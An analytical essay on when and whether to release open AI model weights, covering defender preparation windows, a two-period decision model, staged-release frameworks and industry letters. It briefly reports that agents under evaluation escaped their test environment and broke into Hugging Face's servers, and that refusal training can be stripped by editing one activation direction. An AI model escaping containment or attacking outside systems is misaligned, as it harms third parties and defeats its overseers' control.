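Defenders learn how long the interval was only after it ends. In April, Glasswing's partners could not know whether they had ten weeks or more than eight months. The interval can also end without a new large training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Toner had warned that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. If an attacker found such a technique and kept it private, defenders would have no release to alert them.

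A long interval in one domain is also weak evidence of a long one in another, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other domains. In biology, the developers that spend the most may have no head start at all. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3. A specialised model that helps design weapons might need just as little. Having the better model may not help defenders much either, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped create.

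Some defences take years. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. A universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's suggestions, will take longer than seven months. Work on such defences has to start before the dangerous capability exists, based on a forecast. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for one biological threat had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known pathogens.

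Secrecy at the frontier shortens the time most defenders have to prepare, because they can't prepare for a capability they don't know about. Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month before the announcement. If GLM-5.3's release marks the end of the interval, the first partners had 150 days and those that joined on 2 June had 94. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than the 200 or so in the project. Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a flaw before it is patched would help attackers. But if a company kept such a model entirely to itself, other defenders might not learn what it could do until someone else released a similar one.

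Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in August and published the weights three weeks after the announcement. That delay is longer than Anthropic's average patching time but much shorter than the 90 days the software industry normally allows for patching.

### Why a short interval is still worth using

Toner accepts most of these objections. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She still thinks making the most of each interval is better than trying to prevent access indefinitely.

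Her argument doesn't depend on defenders finishing before an equally capable open-weight model appears. Mozilla's 271 fixes will still protect people who install them after that model is released, however soon that is, and they also protect against human hackers and hosted models.

Fixing only some of a network's flaws can reduce the risk of a break-in less than it seems to. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, and any one is enough to get in. The attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. Fixing 50 flaws lowers it only to 92%, while fixing 90 lowers it to 40%. Defenders who can't fix nearly everything in time may therefore do better to concentrate on a few critical systems and spend the rest of the interval on backups and recovery plans, which limit the damage however the attacker gets in.

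## Arguments over when, and whether, to release weights

Delaying a release gives defenders time to prepare, but everyone else goes without the weights in the meantime. Economists have studied choices like this since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that a simple comparison of expected benefits and harms misses a drawback of irreversible steps, which is that whoever takes one gives up the chance to act on what they would have learned by waiting. This holds even for someone indifferent to risk.

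### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer can publish a finished model now or one period later. The public gets a benefit b in each period the weights are available. With probability p, release also causes a one-off harm L, and the developer learns at the end of the first period whether it would.

Releasing now has an expected value of

2b − pL.

A developer who waits publishes in the second period only if the model turns out to be safe, which is worth

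(1 − p)b.

Waiting is therefore better when

pL > b(1 + p).

With b = 1 and p = 0.1, waiting is better than publishing now if L is above 11. A developer who asked only whether release does more good than harm would publish at any L up to 20, even though waiting is better between 11 and 20. At L = 15, for example, publishing now is worth 0.5, waiting is worth 0.9, and never publishing is worth 0.

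This calculation counts benefits and harms to everyone. A company that gains customers by being first and would bear little of the harm has a reason to publish sooner than the calculation supports, while one that earns more by selling hosted access has a reason to wait longer.

Now suppose a rival has an equally good model and will publish it in the second period whatever the first developer learns. If the model is dangerous, the harm happens anyway. Waiting is then worth b − pL, which is b less than releasing now, so the first developer has cost the public a period of benefits and prevented nothing. If the rival publishes only with probability q, the gain from waiting is

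(1 − q)p(L − b) − b.

| Chance that the rival publishes | Gain from waiting, L = 15 | Gain from waiting, L = 30 | Waiting is better if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 1.90 | 11 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 1.18 | 14.3 |
| 50% | −0.30 | 0.45 | 21 |
| 75% | −0.65 | −0.28 | 41 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −1.00 | never |

Unreliable tests do the same damage as a rival. If the developer's tests catch only half of dangerous models, it will publish the other half itself, which raises the threshold from 11 to 21 even with no rival. This is a realistic worry. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* records that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

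The simple case also leaves out two things that favour waiting. One is that defenders can use the first period to prepare. If their preparations prevent a share d of the harm, waiting is better even when a rival is certain to release, provided pdL > b. At L = 30, they would have to prevent more than a third of the harm.

The developer can also host the model while it waits, and keep hosting it if the weights prove too dangerous to publish. If safe hosted access provides a share h of the benefit of published weights, the threshold without a rival falls from 11 to 11(1 − h). At h = 80%, waiting is better once L exceeds 2.2. The economic case for releasing a model in stages depends largely on h being high.

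### The case for releasing early

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, defends open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the launch of Kimi K3, when the Trump administration was considering action against open models. The letter had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft.

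The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses. They say that many outside researchers can examine an open-weight model, while a closed one can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also argue that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in too few hands.

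The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. It concludes that governments shouldn't prohibit open weights, which leaves room for testing a model before release or withholding it. OpenAI and Google both signed the letter, and both offer their most capable models only as hosted services. Many other signatories sell chips or hosting to people who run open-weight models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

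Some good evidence supports the scrutiny argument. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. They found, for example, that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove its refusals. But the developer could have given vetted researchers the same access without publishing the weights.

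In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal argues more explicitly for openness as the default. He compares AI with cars, where the law places separate duties on manufacturers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol. He would make model developers responsible for testing, download sites for file integrity, and product builders for what a model may do without human approval. Governments would block publication only in the exceptional cases that meet his two-part test.

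This works well for accidents, because a business that connects a model to its database can limit the damage the model might do. It protects less against deliberate attacks, because an attacker builds his own product and gives it whatever permissions he likes. The founder accepts that if a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, its release might be the last moment anyone had meaningful control.

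### The case for releasing in stages

Staged release has a precedent in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it first published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent master's graduates had already published their own replication of the full model in August.

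In the terms of the two-period case, OpenAI waited, found no sign of the harm and released GPT-2, but a rival had published before the wait ended. The delay had only minor drawbacks and probably prevented little harm, but GPT-2 is weak evidence about dangerous models because it turned out to be much less harmful than OpenAI had feared.

Tse and colleagues, whose framework is a joint work of Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, sort models into three zones:

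| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | publishes the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | tolerable only with extra safeguards | releases in stages, to approved users, or as a hosted model while it evaluates publication |
| Red | unacceptable | suspends release |

They argue that an open-weight model should move into a higher zone at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because hosting safeguards reduce some of the risk. The yellow zone is the hardest to manage because most of its usual precautions depend on hosting the model.

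Tse and colleagues leave the borders between the framework's zones to holistic judgement and explicitly reject a separate test for each factor, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. They also base the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models, and a model well below that frontier needs only light checks. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model could qualify for lighter checks without becoming any safer.

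The framework Z.ai co-wrote with Concordia AI uses Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as its example of staged release. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Axios reported. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company restricted the sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. It also launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia's work with Z.ai gives him a possible conflict of interest, but nobody seems to have produced an earlier case.

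Z.ai had good reason to pause. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws but did not intend it to get so much better at exploiting them. Its ExploitBench score was 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. A period of testing is likely to be informative when a model's abilities surprise its own developer.

Whether the tests could have changed the outcome is less clear. noze dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days before the deadline Z.ai had set, while Interconnects gives 4 September. Either way, Z.ai had announced a date before finishing its evaluation. In the two-period case, waiting is valuable only because it leaves open the option of not publishing. If Z.ai would have released GLM-5.3 whatever it found, the delay was useful only for giving defenders a head start and for improving safeguards that users can remove.

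Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, says more clearly that the stages needn't end in publication. Its rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. Defenders would get hosted access first. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and the public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safe to publish as defences improve.

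Thinking Machines says fine-tuning on its servers captures most of the benefits of openness while letting it monitor users and revoke access. If so, h is high. But the company sells such a service, Tinker. Users who want to keep their data private or avoid depending on one supplier would also get much less of the benefit. The company admits it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop the process.

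Thinking Machines has so far tested its approach only on easy cases. Before publishing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, it ran its own tests, had four outside organisations look for problems, and trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests. Neither model let people do more than they already could with existing open weights. The company expects the decision whether to release weights to get harder as its models approach the frontier.

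In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, proposing that a model be opened only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Drupal's founder would instead require a government to produce clear evidence of danger before blocking a release. If testers find that a model gives novices some help with laboratory work, but can't tell whether that help is enough to make a weapon, the first rule keeps the weights private and the second allows their publication. Tests are often inconclusive in this way, so the choice of default may matter more than the details of either proposal.

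### The case for withholding the most capable weights

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes furthest. It has one tier for learning, with open weights, one for research and development, with controls that tighten as capability rises, and one for frontier systems, whose weights nobody may download. Regulators or an independent body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest of these ratings determines the tier:

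tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety).

Taking the maximum prevents a developer from offsetting a dangerous capability with good marks elsewhere, but it can produce odd results. A system offered for use in financial market operations belongs in the top tier, even if its abilities are modest. Read literally, the rule would require the developer to keep the system's weights private, but would allow it to publish the same weights if it offered them to students.

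The proposal also leaves unclear how long a top-tier model must stay private. If the top tier means models near the current frontier, each model drops out of it as better ones appear, and the rule only delays publication. If the tier depends mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities, which the paper prefers for this boundary, a model that fails may have to stay private indefinitely, even after someone else publishes an equivalent. The second reading gives much stronger protection while the capability is still private, but much less afterwards.

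On 27 July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed the letter, published a reply to it. Contrary to many people's expectations, he rejected a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

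Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release. He would use the results to judge whether open weights add to the risk. He also supports limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. That threat does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since it could train the most dangerous model in secret.

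His reply doesn't specify what result would be bad enough to stop a release, or say that a government should block a model that fails. Without a consequence for failing, a mandatory test mainly produces information. He adds that testing would work only if it were global, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. Anthropic would benefit commercially from rules that kept strong, free competing models off the market, though the same tests would apply to its own models.

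### Whether others will publish anyway

The two-period case depends heavily on this premise. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable evaluations.

OpenAI had a similar experience in 2026, after it began giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. In an August blog post, *The Defender's Window*, its president, Brockman, complained that other companies had since released open-weight models that were only a few months behind. In CAISI's tests, which support his claim, GLM-5.2 matched the cyber skills of a hosted model only four months older.

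The prospect of a rival releasing a similar model weakens the case for a long delay more than the case for a short one. For six open-weight records set on the ECI between 2024 and 2026, other releases matched one within two weeks, four within 90 days and all six within 130 days. A possible rival release is therefore a serious objection to a developer unilaterally waiting a year, but a weak reason to skip two weeks of tests.

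A general score can also make a rival look closer than it is in a dangerous domain. For example, no open-weight model is known to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so a developer ready to publish one that did could not assume that someone else was about to publish a similar model.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The best example for the letter's side is Hugging Face, which had good reason to want a model that wouldn't refuse its requests during an emergency. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable mistook its reverse engineering for an attack.

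A company can also solve this problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access to advanced cyber capabilities for approved defenders. Such schemes give defenders the model while keeping it from most attackers, which publishing the weights can't do. But small organisations may not know they need approval until they are under attack.

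Evidence that AI helps defenders doesn't by itself show that they need published weights. Z.ai had already identified its 2,436 vulnerabilities when it announced GLM-5.3, before anyone outside the company could download the model. The letter's argument is strongest for defenders who can't get into any hosted scheme or can't send their data to another company.

On the other side, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* makes the familiar point that an attacker needs one successful exploit while a defender must guard against all of them. It adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them fully in the systems attackers are most likely to target. An attacker can tolerate many failures and try again. The paper also cites early polling of experts that suggests the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. A poll is weak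 evidence about a fast-changing technology, and the advantage could reverse once defenders fix the easier flaws.

The balance between attack and defence probably differs by domain. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Amodei worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. If he is right, a developer should set a stricter release threshold for biology than for hacking. No published experiment has directly measured the balance in biology, and the letter's examples of defence are all about cybersecurity.

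### Whether concentrated control is the greater danger

Some defenders of open weights accept that publication carries risks but think powerful closed models carry more. The programmer who writes as antirez believes AI may soon be very dangerous but ranks open weights as the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading company, while its staff are testing a new model.

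The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for his worry about closed companies but much weaker evidence for publishing weights, since publication would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from escaping. Open models helped Hugging Face investigate the attack, but if the agents' own weights had been public, anyone could have used them. The risks from publication can add to the risks inside companies, so a government may need to deal with both.

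Concentration of power is harder to test than a model's skill at hacking. Downloaded weights protect customers against a sudden shutdown like that of Fable 5. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open weights in the United States would favour closed systems at home and give other countries the lead in open models. Even *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* concedes that restricting frontier access concentrates capability.

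But releasing weights spreads less power than the letter suggests, because running a large model at scale still takes chips. A start-up with a copy of Kimi K3 can't match a company with a hundred thousand processors, but it can leave a supplier that treats it badly, which is a real check on that supplier. The weights do much less to protect people from a government with its own data centres and secret model, which is the concentration of power that Amodei fears most.

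### Whether one developer's restraint changes the floor

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two or three weeks, depending on which release date is correct. Artificial Analysis gave the model the same general score as Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, so by that measure the delay held back no new capability. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's tests and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. If those figures are right, the delay postponed a large rise in openly available capability in one dangerous domain. A longer delay would have postponed it further, until somebody else matched the model.

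OpenAI's restrictions on its cyber models are a poorer test. Brockman's complaint shows that others caught up within months despite the restrictions. But the restrictions may still have delayed attackers, who would have had the capability at once if OpenAI had published the weights.

One developer's restraint achieves less when many others could publish a similar model. Suppose ten developers have such a model, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it this year. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If one developer decides never to publish, that chance falls only to 87%. If all ten follow a standard that reduces each one's chance to 2%, the overall chance falls to 18%.

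Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for shared standards of this kind, beginning with voluntary guidelines and moving towards law. Such standards are fragile. If nine developers comply and the tenth is certain to publish, the weights come out anyway, so the agreement has to include whoever is keenest to release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts that some developers will publish regardless, and claims only that its rules would make the release of frontier weights rarer and more costly.

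A developer can also influence others by example. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 helped make staged release a familiar idea. Seven years later, Z.ai, a Chinese company with a strong commercial interest in open weights, adopted a short version of it by delaying GLM-5.3 for a few weeks. If Z.ai's rivals do the same with their next models, its restraint will have had a larger effect than that one delay. Moonshot had an early opportunity to follow when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, but it doesn't appear to have announced a comparable delay.
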